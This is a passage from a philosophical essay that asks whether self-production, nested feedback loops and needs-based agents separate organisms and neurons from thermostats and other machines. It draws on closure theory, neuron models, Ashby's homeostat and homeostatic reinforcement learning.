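An animal's organs don't make one another in the direct way that enzymes make a membrane. For whole bodies, theorists use the idea of organisational closure, which means that a system's working parts depend on one another for their maintenance. Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) apply this idea to blood sugar in *Glycemia Regulation*.

They call a structure a constraint if it steers a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes, as a blood vessel steers blood. The gut absorbs glucose into the blood, cells take it up and break it down for energy, and the liver stores it as glycogen, releases it again and makes more from other molecules. The structures that steer these processes are all made of cells, which need glucose, so by handling glucose the structures help to maintain one another.

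This network can absorb small changes without a separate regulator. Extra glucose speeds up storage, and a build-up of glycogen slows it again. A meal is too large a change, so the pancreas adjusts the network. Its beta cells take up glucose and use it to make ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. More ATP closes certain potassium channels, which changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. The new voltage opens calcium channels, and the incoming calcium makes the cell release insulin. Insulin brings more glucose transporters to the surface of muscle and fat cells and activates the enzyme that builds glycogen. When blood sugar is low, the pancreas's alpha cells release glucagon, which makes the liver break glycogen down.

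Bich and colleagues think the usual feedback diagram of glucose, insulin and glucagon leaves out too much. Insulin also restrains the neighbouring alpha cells. In type 1 diabetes this restraint is lost along with the beta cells, so the alpha cells release glucagon even though blood sugar is already high, and the liver then adds more sugar. An engineer could include insulin's effect on alpha cells in a larger diagram, so that effect doesn't by itself distinguish a body from a machine.

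A more important difference is where the regulators come from. Beta cells live on the glucose they help to regulate, and the body supplies them with oxygen. If regulation fails badly enough, the beta cells die too, whereas a thermostat stays intact when its heating system fails. Bich and colleagues conclude that a steady value is the goal in a machine, but in an organism it is a means of staying alive, and the organism can change the value when another serves it better.

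### The neuron's own stake

According to Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, Jonas claimed in a short appendix that DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals stand outside metabolism and keep the same matter. If he were right, a neuron would be more like a thermostat than other cells are. Dheur and Saupe reject the claim and argue that Jonas's own general view counts against it. Most neurons in the cortex live as long as the animal, but they keep replacing their proteins, typically over days or weeks. They also begin to die within minutes without oxygen, so a neuron is precarious and does have something at stake.

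A neuron's firing-rate set point has less to do with the cell's own survival, because only extreme deviations from it threaten the cell. Severe overexcitation lets in so much calcium that it can kill a neuron, and young neurons that stay silent are more likely to die during development. Smaller deviations mainly affect the circuit. By contrast, the further blood sugar strays from normal, the closer it gets to a lethal level. Some neurons have another loop that is more closely tied to their own survival. When their ATP runs low, potassium channels like those in beta cells open and make them fire less, which saves energy.

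A defender can connect the firing-rate loop to survival through the whole animal. The loop keeps the visual cortex working, vision helps the animal find food, and the food keeps the neuron alive. But a thermostat in an Antarctic research station can also contribute to its own upkeep by keeping alive the engineers who repair it. If such indirect dependence were enough, the thermostat would have a stake in the heating.

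The neuron's dependence differs from the thermostat's. The thermostat would last for years without its engineers, while the neuron needs its supply from minute to minute. The neuron also makes the receptors and channels that its loop uses, whereas the thermostat's spare parts come from elsewhere. The two therefore differ even if the firing-rate target serves the circuit, because the difference lies in how the neuron maintains its regulating parts, not in the target.

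### Flames and robots that recharge

A candle flame is precarious too. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, the heat turns it to vapour, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. If any step stops, the flame goes out. A flame also replaces its matter far faster than a dog does. Nobody thinks a flame has a mind, so a defender can't say that precariousness is sufficient for one.

Bich and colleagues distinguish organisms from flames and whirlpools, which depend mostly on outside conditions and arise again whenever those conditions recur. An organism makes most of the structures that direct its energy, whereas a flame doesn't make its wick. The difference seems partly one of degree, since the flame melts its own fuel. García-Valdecasas notes that Mossio and Bich, two leading defenders of closure, have reluctantly allowed that things like flames and whirlpools might be non-living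 systems that determine themselves.

García-Valdecasas prefers to distinguish organisms from flames and whirlpools by how they use energy. In his view, a flame or a whirlpool uses up the energy difference that drives it as fast as it can, whereas the linked processes in an organism limit one another. This argument relies on a principle of maximum entropy production, and physicists disagree about how widely that principle holds. Organisms also don't always limit their energy use, since bacteria in a flask of sugar water will multiply until the sugar is gone.

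Adaptivity separates a candle flame from a bacterium more clearly. A bacterium that is short of sugar changes how it swims, but a flame that is running out of wax does nothing that would get it more wax or make the wax last.

A floor-cleaning robot does something like this when it returns to its dock with 15% of its charge left. It detects a tendency toward a limit and reverses it. But when its battery runs flat, its motors, wheels and program remain, and someone can recharge it a month later. If it kept its learned map of the house only in memory that needs power, a flat battery would destroy the map. That robot would have something to lose, though most of the machine would survive. Khadangi adds that a controller might vigorously protect its running time while everything important inside it remained replaceable. Conversely, people who are asleep or deeply depressed may do little to preserve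 themselves, but they are still subjects.

A machine whose parts decayed unless it renewed them would be a harder case. Among ordinary systems, the relevant features come apart like this:

| System | Falls apart if its activity stops | Makes its own working parts | Acts to avoid its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | No | No | No |
| Laptop with a fan | No | No | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No |
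| Recharging robot | No | No | Yes |
| Active bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly not through its firing-rate loop |

### Who benefits

If an organism has something at stake, someone or something must stand to gain or lose. García-Valdecasas argues that organisational closure doesn't identify this beneficiary. He describes three kinds of molecule, A, B and C, where A speeds up the making of B, B speeds up the making of C, and C speeds up the making of A. Given raw materials, all three multiply. Each kind depends on the others, as the parts of an organism do, but the original A molecules gain nothing when new ones appear. He says that "A in general" and "the set" can't benefit either, because they are abstractions.

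Maturana and Varela would not have counted this set as autopoietic, because it doesn't make its own boundary. García-Valdecasas finds that exclusion somewhat arbitrary, since Varela defined living things by their organisation, not their materials. But a boundary is also part of a thing's organisation. Without one, it is unclear which molecules belong to the set and which are floating nearby, and therefore what could benefit.

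García-Valdecasas also uses a point from the philosopher Peter Hacker. Thermostats and sweat glands are both homeostatic mechanisms, but Hacker denies that this is what makes either of them purposive. In his view, a thermostat has a purpose because someone designed it to do some good, and a sweat gland has one because it does the organism some good, so the difference between them does not lie in the feedback loop.

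To explain how a beneficiary could arise, García-Valdecasas uses the "autogen", a hypothetical system that Terrence Deacon proposed. In an autogen, molecules that speed up one another's production also make a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell encloses the molecules, and the reactions stop for lack of raw material. If the shell breaks where raw material is available, the reactions start again and build a new one. The reactions and the shell's assembly each keep the other from running to its end, and García-Valdecasas regards the whole as an individual that works for its own sake.

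The autogen does make it clearer which thing benefits. But an intact autogen is inactive, like a thermostat in summer, and has to break before it does anything. Its only benefit is that it, or something very like it, continues to exist. A bacterium also has a boundary and keeps itself in existence, so a defender of closure can name the bacterium as the beneficiary without adopting Deacon's theory. Whether continued existence is good for the bacterium in any sense that involves feeling is a separate question.

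### From life to mind

The philosopher Evan Thompson based a theory of mind on these ideas in *Mind in Life* (2007). He defends strong continuity, the view that mind is an enriched form of what is already basic to life. He describes cognition as "sense-making", in which an adaptive system responds to its surroundings as better or worse for itself. The system must also be autonomous, meaning that its processes depend on one another and together mark it off as a unit. An autopoietic system is an autonomous system that also makes its own physical boundary.

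Wheeler argues that Thompson's account has a problem however one interprets it. Thompson usually treats autonomy as possible without autopoiesis, and he counts nervous systems and insect colonies as autonomous. On this reading, cognition requires only adaptive autonomy, while life also requires autopoiesis. Life is then an enriched form of cognition, whereas the claim that mind grows out of life would suggest the reverse. An adaptive, autonomous robot with no living parts would also be cognitive, but if only autopoiesis gives a system purposes of its own, the robot's purposes would be derived. A system made up of a person and a device would then have both kinds of purpose, which is awkward because Thompson thinks of purposes as belonging to a system as a whole.

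In other passages Thompson seems to say that autonomy requires autopoiesis. If so, life and cognition are the same thing, and it is hard to see how a nervous system, which isn't autopoietic, could be a basis for cognition. On either reading, every living thing has a mind of some sort. Wheeler thinks this comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, and that it hides the question of how minds arose. He finds it more plausible that non-mental features of life become mental when enriched.

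The objector can replace the thermostat with a bacterium. If K means adaptive self-production, a bacterium regulates in way K, and many people would say it has no mind. This version of the objection is weaker, because it is less obvious that a bacterium has no mind than that a thermostat has none. Still, Thompson can't settle the matter by defining cognition so that bacteria have it. A defender who claims only that K is necessary for having a mind avoids the problem.

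### Two direct answers from 2026

Bishop and Nasuto discuss the thermostat in a reply to the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who agrees that labels such as "1" and "0" depend on an observer but holds that a machine's causal organisation doesn't. He proposes that consciousness depends on having the right kind of causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto answer that thermostats and neurons both contain voltage changes that cause further changes, and that this similarity doesn't make either of them conscious. They think the important question is whether a system produces itself and keeps itself away from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no energy differences remain to drive change.

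They take their account of norms from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A representation is correct if acting on it helps maintain the system, and incorrect otherwise. By this standard, the bacterium makes a mistake when it treats a useless chemical as food. A thermostat that misreads the temperature makes a mistake only by the standard of the people who rely on it, because its own condition doesn't depend on the reading.

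Bishop and Nasuto also consider the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which is roughly that an effective regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. They grant that a thermostat contains a model in this sense. The theorem is only about what good regulation requires, so it gives no reason to think that whatever meets the requirement is conscious.

Bishop and Nasuto reply to Kanai that two systems could share a causal organisation although only one of them produced itself. But producing one's own parts is a causal process, so the two systems would not have exactly the same causal organisation. Kanai could include self-production in the organisation he thinks matters. Bishop and Nasuto allow that a non-biological system might in principle be conscious, though they also cite Robert Rosen's argument that no mechanism can have the closure of a living thing.

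Khadangi instead asks whether a system inherits the consequences of its own discriminations, such as perceptions or choices of action, and sets four conditions for this. The system must continue through an unbroken chain of physical causes, and it must itself settle which of several possible courses it takes. The result must affect its later discriminations, if only briefly. Finally, these consequences must stay within the same chain of causes and not pass to a substitute.

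A thermostat fails the test because it builds up no internal history that a replacement would lack. It affects the temperature it will later detect, but Khadangi points out that a falling stone also affects its own future, so this isn't enough to pass.

A controller with an integral term builds up a history. On a long hill, a cruise control's integral term grows until it is large enough to hold the car's speed. If someone swapped in a new unit halfway up, with its integral at zero, the car would slow down until the new unit had built up its own. The accumulated errors affect each later correction, so the cruise control seems to come close to meeting the conditions. A defender might say that it only follows a formula and settles nothing for itself, but the bacterium's chemistry follows rules too. This is consistent with Khadangi's view, which allows simple controllers to qualify, but it means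 the criterion may not separate neurons from controllers already in use.

One could copy the old integral into the new unit, and the car would not slow down. Khadangi holds that the possibility of copying a system doesn't matter, but that actually replacing it breaks the chain. In 12 trials with language models, Khadangi saved the state of a running process, ended the process and rebuilt the state in a new one, which produced exactly the same results. So the chain can break while the computation stays the same, but it is then unclear why the break should matter to experience when it made no difference to anything measured.

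Khadangi does not require a system to have its existence at stake. The cruise control could inherit the consequences of its corrections and still sit unused in a garage all winter without harm. Bishop and Nasuto's criterion excludes the cruise control because its existence is not at stake, so their criterion gives the firmer answer to the thermostat objection.

### What existing controllers lack

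Organisms differ from the controllers now in ordinary use by a combination of features. An active organism consists of parts that decay, and its own network of processes keeps replacing them, including the parts that do the regulating. It also changes what it does when this network is close to failing. Flames and laptops each have some of these features, but no thermostat, cruise control or industrial controller has all of them. If K is the whole combination, premise 2 is false, and the objector has no familiar machine to substitute for the thermostat.

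The combination belongs to the animal and to each of its living cells, but not to firing-rate homeostasis by itself. If we describe a neuron's regulation only as a loop that returns its firing rate to 5 Hz, it has no more at stake than a cruise control. The neuron's regulation differs because a cell that would otherwise fall apart makes the receptors, channels and enzymes that carry out the correction.

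## Regulation nested over several timescales

A defender of homeostatic criteria might distinguish neurons from thermostats by how their feedback loops are organized. A household thermostat has one loop, while a neuron has many that work over timescales from milliseconds to weeks, and some of them regulate others. If K means regulation of regulation, premise 2 of the objection is false, because nothing in the thermostat adjusts how it responds to errors.

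### Fast and slow changes in ion channels

One loop regulates another if it changes the other's set point or how it responds. A neuron's fastest loop is electrical. When the voltage across the membrane rises far enough, sodium channels open and drive it higher, then potassium channels open and bring it back down, which completes a spike. Slower processes change the channels. Within seconds, enzymes can attach phosphate groups to a channel, which shifts the range of voltages at which it opens. Over minutes to weeks, the cell makes new channels and removes old ones, which changes their density in the membrane. Over hours or days, synaptic scaling changes how strongly the neuron responds to its input.

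*Relative timescale of channel voltage dependence and channel density regulation impacts assembly* (Mondal, Calabrese and Marder, 2025) presents a model of how the two kinds of channel change work together. The simulated neuron has three calcium sensors. One responds to the calcium that enters with spikes, one to the slower wave beneath each burst of spikes, and one to the average level. The modellers found the sensors' targets by trial and error, so that a neuron meeting them would fire in regular bursts. When the readings miss the targets, the model shifts the channels' voltage dependence with a time constant of 6 seconds and changes their density with a time constant of 600 seconds.

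Twenty model neurons started with few channels, in random proportions, and all developed regular bursting. None did so when the modellers held channel density fixed. When the modellers slowed the voltage shifts to a timescale of 600 seconds, or switched them off, all 20 neurons still reached their calcium targets, but the spacing of their bursts and the height of their spikes differed. Without the shifts, for example, the neurons ended up with more of the potassium channels that end each burst. So the speed of the voltage shifts, the fast process in the model, helped determine which of many acceptable states a neuron reached.

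The speed of the voltage shifts also affected recovery. Mondal and colleagues raised the potassium outside the neurons to 2.5 times its normal level, which stopped all 20 from bursting. Eleven recovered whether the shifts were fast, slow or off. Eight needed this extra layer of regulation and recovered only with the shifts on. Of these eight, two needed fast shifts and two needed slow ones.

In a sequel, *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026) exposed the same 20 model neurons to high potassium for three half-hour periods, with half-hour breaks between them. Real neurons in the crab stomach recover faster from repeated exposures, although their normal activity looks unchanged. The model neurons did this too. Nineteen took longer to resume bursting in the first exposure than in later ones, and the other was fast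 from the start.

Mondal and colleagues reran the experiment from altered starting points to find out where the neurons retained the effect of the first exposure. When they kept the final channel densities and reset the voltage dependence, every neuron resumed bursting almost at once. When they kept the voltage dependence and reset the densities, 18 of the 20 were again slow to resume. The densities had changed a great deal during the first exposure and much less afterwards, while the voltage dependence switched between one state for high potassium and another for normal conditions.

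Swapping the two speeds removed this division of labour. The voltage shifts, now slow, hardly changed during the exposures and stored no trace, and switching them off made almost no difference. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the swap abolishes the lasting adaptation. But their example neuron still recovered faster on later exposures, so the result is better evidence about where the trace is stored than about whether a neuron needs this arrangement to recover faster with repetition.

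The model is also less deeply nested than it may look. Both processes regulate the neuron's electrical activity, but they respond to the same calcium error and neither sets a target for the other, so they are parallel loops on top of a third.

### Two loops for two quantities

Side-by-side loops can still do something that one loop can't. Cannon and Miller (2017), in *Stable Control of Firing Rate Mean and Variance by Dual Homeostatic Mechanisms*, considered a neuron that adjusts both the strength of its synapses, g, and its excitability, x. In a simplified form of their example, the firing rate is

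r = gI + x

where I is the input after the neuron has smoothed it. If the input has mean m and standard deviation s, the firing rate has mean gm + x and standard deviation gs. With targets chosen for illustration, the two slow mechanisms follow the rules

τ_x dx/dt = 5 − r and τ_g dg/dt = g(29 − r²)

where τ_x and τ_g are long time constants. Excitability stops drifting when the mean rate is 5 Hz. The synapses stop drifting when the average of r² is 29. That average equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so at a mean of 5 the variance must be 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 Hz.

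Suppose the input has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron settles at g = 2 and x = −3. Then the input's fluctuations double, and the firing rate's standard deviation jumps to 4 Hz. The two mechanisms bring the neuron to g = 1 and x = 1, which restores the firing rate's mean of 5 Hz and standard deviation of 2 Hz. If only excitability could change, the standard deviation would stay at 4 Hz, because x shifts the rate without affecting its spread. If only the synapses could change, the neuron would settle at a mean of about 4.1 Hz and a standard deviation of about 3.5 Hz, missing both targets.

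The pair fails to settle in several conditions. With a perfectly constant input, the variance is zero whatever g is, so excitability pushes the rate toward 5 Hz while the synapses push it toward the square root of 29, about 5.4 Hz. The synapses then strengthen and excitability falls without limit, which is called windup. If the synapses' target is below 25, the square of excitability's target, the neuron would need a negative variance to meet both. In that case, for example with a target of 16, the synapses weaken until the neuron receives no input.

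Swapping the rules, so that excitability responds to r² and the synapses to r, makes a balance possible when the synapses have the lower target, but that balance is unstable. If the variance is slightly too high, excitability falls, which lowers the mean rate. The synapses then strengthen, which raises the variance further.

In this example it doesn't matter whether the synapses or the excitability change faster, as long as both are much slower than the fluctuations in firing. The advantage comes from having two adjustable parts for two quantities, as in a building with a heater for temperature and a humidifier for moisture.

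### Calcium and neuromodulation

The brain also changes what its neurons do, often by releasing neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. In *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function*, Fyon and Drion (2026) asked how a neuron can make this switch while calcium homeostasis is adjusting the same ion channels. They simulated 200 neurons that fired alike but had different mixtures of channels.

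In one version, neuromodulation changed the density of two types of channel by a set amount, whatever the neuron was doing. The neurons began to burst and their calcium rose. Calcium homeostasis then returned calcium to its target, but it changed channel densities in the proportions suited to steady firing. Many neurons stopped bursting or burst abnormally, even though their calcium was at its target.

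In the other version, neuromodulation was itself a feedback loop. It calculated the channel densities each neuron needed for bursting and adjusted them with a proportional–integral controller, a type common in industry. This loop was far faster than calcium homeostasis, so it restored the right proportions whenever homeostasis began to pull a neuron away from bursting. The neurons ended up bursting at their target calcium level.

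The two loops can settle only if some mixture of channels meets both targets. When Fyon and Drion blocked one type of calcium channel, half the model neurons stopped bursting, but all of those later recovered because other channels could do the blocked channel's job. When they blocked the sodium channels that start a spike, the neurons recovered neither bursting nor their calcium level. When they blocked a type of potassium channel, nearly all the neurons resumed bursting, but only after Fyon and Drion changed the neuromodulation target, even though the two loops were well separated.

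### Ashby's homeostat

Machines with feedback loops that adjust other loops are older than any of these models. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one, the homeostat, to show how a nervous system could adapt without anyone telling it what to do.

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the wire picked up a voltage that depended on where the magnet pointed. Each unit sent out a current roughly proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. The currents from the other units flowed through coils that pushed the unit's own magnet. A switch set the direction of each push, and an adjustable resistor set its strength.

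With some settings, the magnets moved to the centre and returned there when Ashby pushed them. With others, a small push grew as it passed from unit to unit, and the magnets swung away faster and faster. So far this is an ordinary feedback system, stable or unstable depending on how its units are connected.

Ashby then added a second loop. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and moved a rotary switch to its next position. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until a setting brought the magnet back.

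In one demonstration Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection, so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't planned for when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed it.

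Ashby called a system ultrastable if it has a second, slower loop that changes the first when an essential quantity leaves its limits. Di Paolo (2006) calls this double feedback in lecture slides. An animal acts on its environment and perceives the results, and a separate loop changes how it acts when a quantity it needs to keep within bounds strays outside them. Ashby compared the homeostat to an automatic pilot connected backwards. An ordinary autopilot connected this way would roll the plane further over until it crashed, but an ultrastable one would change its own connections until they corrected the roll. An ultrastable thermostat could likewise repair miswiring that made it heat a hot room.

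The method is limited because it searches blindly. If one setting in four is stable, the machine needs four attempts on average. If ten units each had an even chance of a good setting, and all ten had to be right at once, it would need 1,024. Still, Ashby's machine regulated its own regulation in electrical hardware before digital thermostats existed. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a moving version that uses the same principle, reconfiguring itself at random when an essential variable passes its upper or lower bound.

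### Loops within loops in industry

Engineers usually prefer to plan how control loops are nested. In cascade control, the output of one controller is the set point of another. In a factory tank, for example, an outer controller measures the water level and sets a target inflow. An inner controller measures the actual inflow and adjusts a valve to match the target.

Suppose that when the level is e centimetres too low, the outer controller raises the inner loop's target flow by e/10 centimetres a minute. Flow is measured here by how fast it raises the level. The inner loop brings the flow to its target with a time constant of one minute. If the pressure in the supply pipe drops and the flow falls by 0.5 centimetres a minute, the inner loop starts to open the valve at once, and the level falls by only about 0.4 centimetres before recovering. If the outer controller moved the valve directly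 and nothing measured the flow, the level would settle 5 centimetres too low, because the controller would add the missing 0.5 centimetres a minute only when the error was that large.

The gain depends on the inner loop being much faster. If a is its time constant in minutes, the level follows the equation

a·d²e/dt² + de/dt + e/10 = 0

When a is 1, a tank that starts 10 centimetres too low fills smoothly without overshooting. When a is 10, the inner loop is as slow as the outer one, and the level rises 1.6 centimetres above its target. When a is 40, it overshoots by 4.4 centimetres and swings up and down several times. The level overshoots because the outer controller keeps signalling for more water while the flow it signalled for earlier is still arriving. To avoid any overshoot, a must be at most 2.5, so the inner loop must be at least four times as fast as the outer one. Real valves and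 sensors add further delays, which can make the swings grow instead of dying out.

Adaptive control comes closer to the neuron's slow changes in its own channels. The same movement of an aircraft's control surfaces turns the plane more sharply at high speed. An adaptive autopilot estimates how strongly the plane is responding and adjusts its gain to compensate, halving it if the response to a given movement doubles. Engineers usually make this adjustment much slower than the steering, since otherwise the two can disturb each other.

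A chemical plant can combine these methods. One loop holds a valve in position within a second or so, another holds a flow steady over several seconds, and a third holds a tank's temperature steady over many minutes. A supervisory program may change the temperature target every few hours, and an adaptive routine may retune the gains over several days. The plant has about as many layers of regulation as a neuron, over a similar range of timescales.

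### How much nesting would be enough

An objector can therefore use a chemical plant as the counterexample instead of a household thermostat. If K means that one control loop regulates another, the plant meets the criterion, as does a car that adjusts its target speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. A defender can require more layers than any existing machine has, but must then explain why that number of layers matters.

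The layers are hard to count because we can describe the valve and its motor, or the opening and closing of a neuron's channels, either as a single part or as a separate loop. If a criterion depended on the count, whether a system had a mind would depend partly on how someone chose to describe it.

Vagueness alone isn't a fatal problem, because many real differences have no sharp boundary. A defender could also argue that something new appears at a particular number of mechanisms. In Cannon and Miller's result, for example, two mechanisms can hold both the mean and the variance of a firing rate, where one generally can't. But this is only better control of a firing rate, and a heater and a humidifier have the same advantage over a heater alone. Nobody has shown that any depth of nesting brings a new ability connected with experience.

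Without a threshold, the defender could say that more nesting means more mind. A plant with five layers would then have more of a mind than an animal cell with three. Heart muscle cells are also a problem. They change the behaviour of their channels within seconds or minutes and replace the channels over hours or days, but few people think a heart has experiences of its own.

Nesting is also easy to copy, because it depends on how processes affect one another and at what relative speeds. Engineers can usually add another layer with a sensor and some code, and the fast loop in Fyon and Drion's model neurons is already a controller from engineering. Nesting may still be necessary for mind, since a neuron with one unchanging loop would cope badly with a changing world, but it is not sufficient, for much the same reason that integral control is not.

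### What the top loop protects

A defender can answer that layers count only if the highest one guards the system's own viability. Ashby partly had this in mind, since he meant the limits on the magnets to represent the limits within which an animal can live, such as those on its temperature. But a magnet that swings past 45 degrees does the homeostat no harm, and the units would remain intact even if the switches found no stable setting.

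Tom Froese and John Stewart argued in 2010 that the early theory of autopoiesis had taken over too much of Ashby's framework, treating an organism as something that stays stable until it is disturbed, like a robot that repairs itself only after damage. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, agree that Ashby's machines are like this, and recall that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter sometimes called the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. But they deny that autopoietic systems are like this. The homeostat's parts are fixed and only their states change, whereas a cell's parts decay and the cell keeps making them, so it is never at rest, even when nothing outside disturbs it.

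The origin of the regulating parts distinguishes a cell from a homeostat better than constant activity does, since a clock never rests either and a programmer could keep a homeostat moving with random pushes. A cell makes the enzymes that change its channels, whereas the homeostat could only choose among 390,625 combinations that Ashby had supplied, using switches it hadn't made. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* concludes more broadly that a theory of life as governed from outside is a dead end and that computational approaches to the mind have the same fault. That goes further than the comparison with cells can support, because a computer program could also control a machine that made its own parts.

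Bich and Arnellos also challenge the idea of a top loop. Ashby's regulators were separate subsystems that controlled the rest. In an autopoietic system, Bich and Arnellos argue, every part can contribute to the response, and although some parts may temporarily control others, none is permanently at the top. If they are right, a defender should ask whether an organism's network as a whole keeps making the parts that do the regulating, instead of looking for the highest controller.

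That requirement excludes the chemical plant, but not because of nesting, since a bacterium with few layers of regulation meets it and a chemical plant with many does not. Nesting could still help a grounding theorist explain how simple life became enriched into mind, because an organism with more layers can cope with more kinds of change. The theorist would then have to explain why coping with more kinds of change should feel like anything. Biologists would also need a way to test whether a given loop protects viability, and such tests have been hard to find. Froese, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *From autopoiesis to self-optimization*, say that autopoiesis has failed to connect with mainstream biology mainly because it is difficult to derive specific hypotheses from it.

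One rough test is to disable a loop and see what the system loses. A cell that stops making proteins soon dies. A crab neuron that doesn't recover its bursting after a potassium shock may survive, but the stomach rhythm that depends on it is disrupted. By this test, the layers that Mondal and colleagues modelled mostly protect the rhythm, which the animal needs in order to eat.

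## Whether a silicon system could regulate itself in the same way

The most demanding homeostatic criterion requires a system to make its own working parts (self-production) and act to keep that process from failing (adaptivity). Bacteria and neurons meet this criterion. Thermostats and chemical plants don't, but nobody designed them to meet it, so they are poor evidence about what a system run by silicon chips could do.

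Engineers have built several kinds of systems that people call self-maintaining. Some programs simulate an agent that has to feed itself, and others act to keep themselves running. Some robots repair or enlarge their own bodies. Unlike these, a synthetic system that made its own parts from raw materials would produce itself as a cell does.

### Simulated agents with needs

Before he defined adaptivity, Di Paolo tried to build something like it. In work he discussed in 2003 as "organismically-inspired robotics", he used an evolutionary algorithm to design small neural networks for simulated robots that steered toward lights. Each artificial neuron had a target range of firing rates, and its connections changed only when its rate left that range. The algorithm selected for both reaching lights and keeping neurons in range. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which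 made them turn away from the lights. Their neurons went out of range, their connections changed, and some robots eventually steered toward lights again, although they had never encountered this disturbance while evolving.

The loop works much like Ashby's second loop, but it protects nothing the robots need. Approaching the lights kept their neurons in range only because the algorithm had rewarded the two together. A robot whose neurons stayed in range while it drove away from the lights would have kept driving away.

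Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) complain in *Need is All You Need* that earlier designers of such systems worked "from the outside-in", telling a system to keep arbitrary values in range and calling those values homeostatic. They say that changes in these values had no effect on how well the system worked. This is a little unfair to Di Paolo's robots, whose connections did change when their neurons left the range, but the ranges themselves were arbitrary.

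Di Paolo later looked for something that could belong to a robot itself. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) raises the possibility that habits are self-sustaining units, apart from the organism that has them. Each repetition of a habit makes the next more likely, and a habit fades if nobody practises it, so a robot with a factory-made body might still have habits that persist only through its own activity. But smoking is also a self-sustaining habit, and nobody thinks the habit has a mind separate from the smoker's.

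A newer approach builds needs into reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Designers usually award points from outside, as in a game. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, the agent earns reward by reducing a need. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes the need, or drive, as a measure of how far the agent's internal state is from its set point. If D is that distance, then

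reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose the set point for energy is 0.7 and a meal adds 0.2. An agent at 0.4 moves to 0.6, which reduces D, its distance from the set point, from 0.3 to 0.1 and earns a reward of 0.2. An agent already at 0.7 moves to 0.9 and earns −0.2. The reward for the same meal therefore depends on how hungry the agent is. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a version in which several sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action.

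*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) adds that such an agent should be vulnerable, meaning that its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state: "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart." A household thermostat isn't vulnerable in this sense.

Some of these agents also seem adaptive. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports that agents designed to keep many courses of action open explore in varied ways when they have plenty of energy and go straight to food when they are running low. In another of its experiments, agents helped a partner only when the designers had included the partner's deviation from its set point in the agent's own drive. This result also shows that a simulated need is only loosely tied to its agent, since a programmer can delete an agent's hunger, or give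 it another agent's, by changing one term in a formula. A bacterium's need for sugar, by contrast, follows from its chemistry, and nobody could remove it without rebuilding the cell.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) extends the idea to robots by treating energy, motor strain and heat as variables with preferred ranges. The paper suggests that penalising the agent when a variable strays may stop success at a task from making up for internal breakdown. Whether it does depends on how large the designer makes the penalties and rewards. If an agent loses 5 points for leaving the range and earns 8 for finishing the task, it will leave the range to finish the task if it maximises its total.

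Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, concede that researchers have not yet fully internalised goals in artificial agents, because they usually program in motives such as "novelty is good". They propose a "mortal agent" whose curiosity would develop out of its need to stay alive. They have not tested the proposal, and the designer would still program in that need.

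When a simulated agent starves, the program typically starts it again with full energy. The computer's chips are in the same condition whether the agent lived or died. Even the simulations closest to biology leave this gap. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in which a catalyst turns simulated particles into links, which join into a closed chain around it. The links decay and new ones replace them. But the model includes the catalyst from the start, so the network doesn't make the catalyst it depends on. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, ask only about simulation models, and a simulation model of autopoiesis need not itself be autopoietic.

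### Programs that depend on their own results

Man and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with a program whose decisions affect its own ability to learn. Their neural network classifies images of handwritten digits, and its learning rate sets how much it adjusts its connections after each image. The digits also act as food or drink. "Ingesting" a digit from 5 to 9 raises the learning rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowers it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network decides whether to ingest the current digit. It tests the current and changed rates on copies of itself, using the images it has just seen, and adopts the rate that gives better accuracy.

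Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by swapping the labels of two random digits, so that every 0 might be labelled "nine", for example. Without swaps, the self-regulating network did slightly worse than one with a fixed learning rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving. When stable periods alternated with unstable ones, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate in the unstable periods but hardly lowered it afterwards. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with Adam, a standard method for adjusting the size of learning steps.

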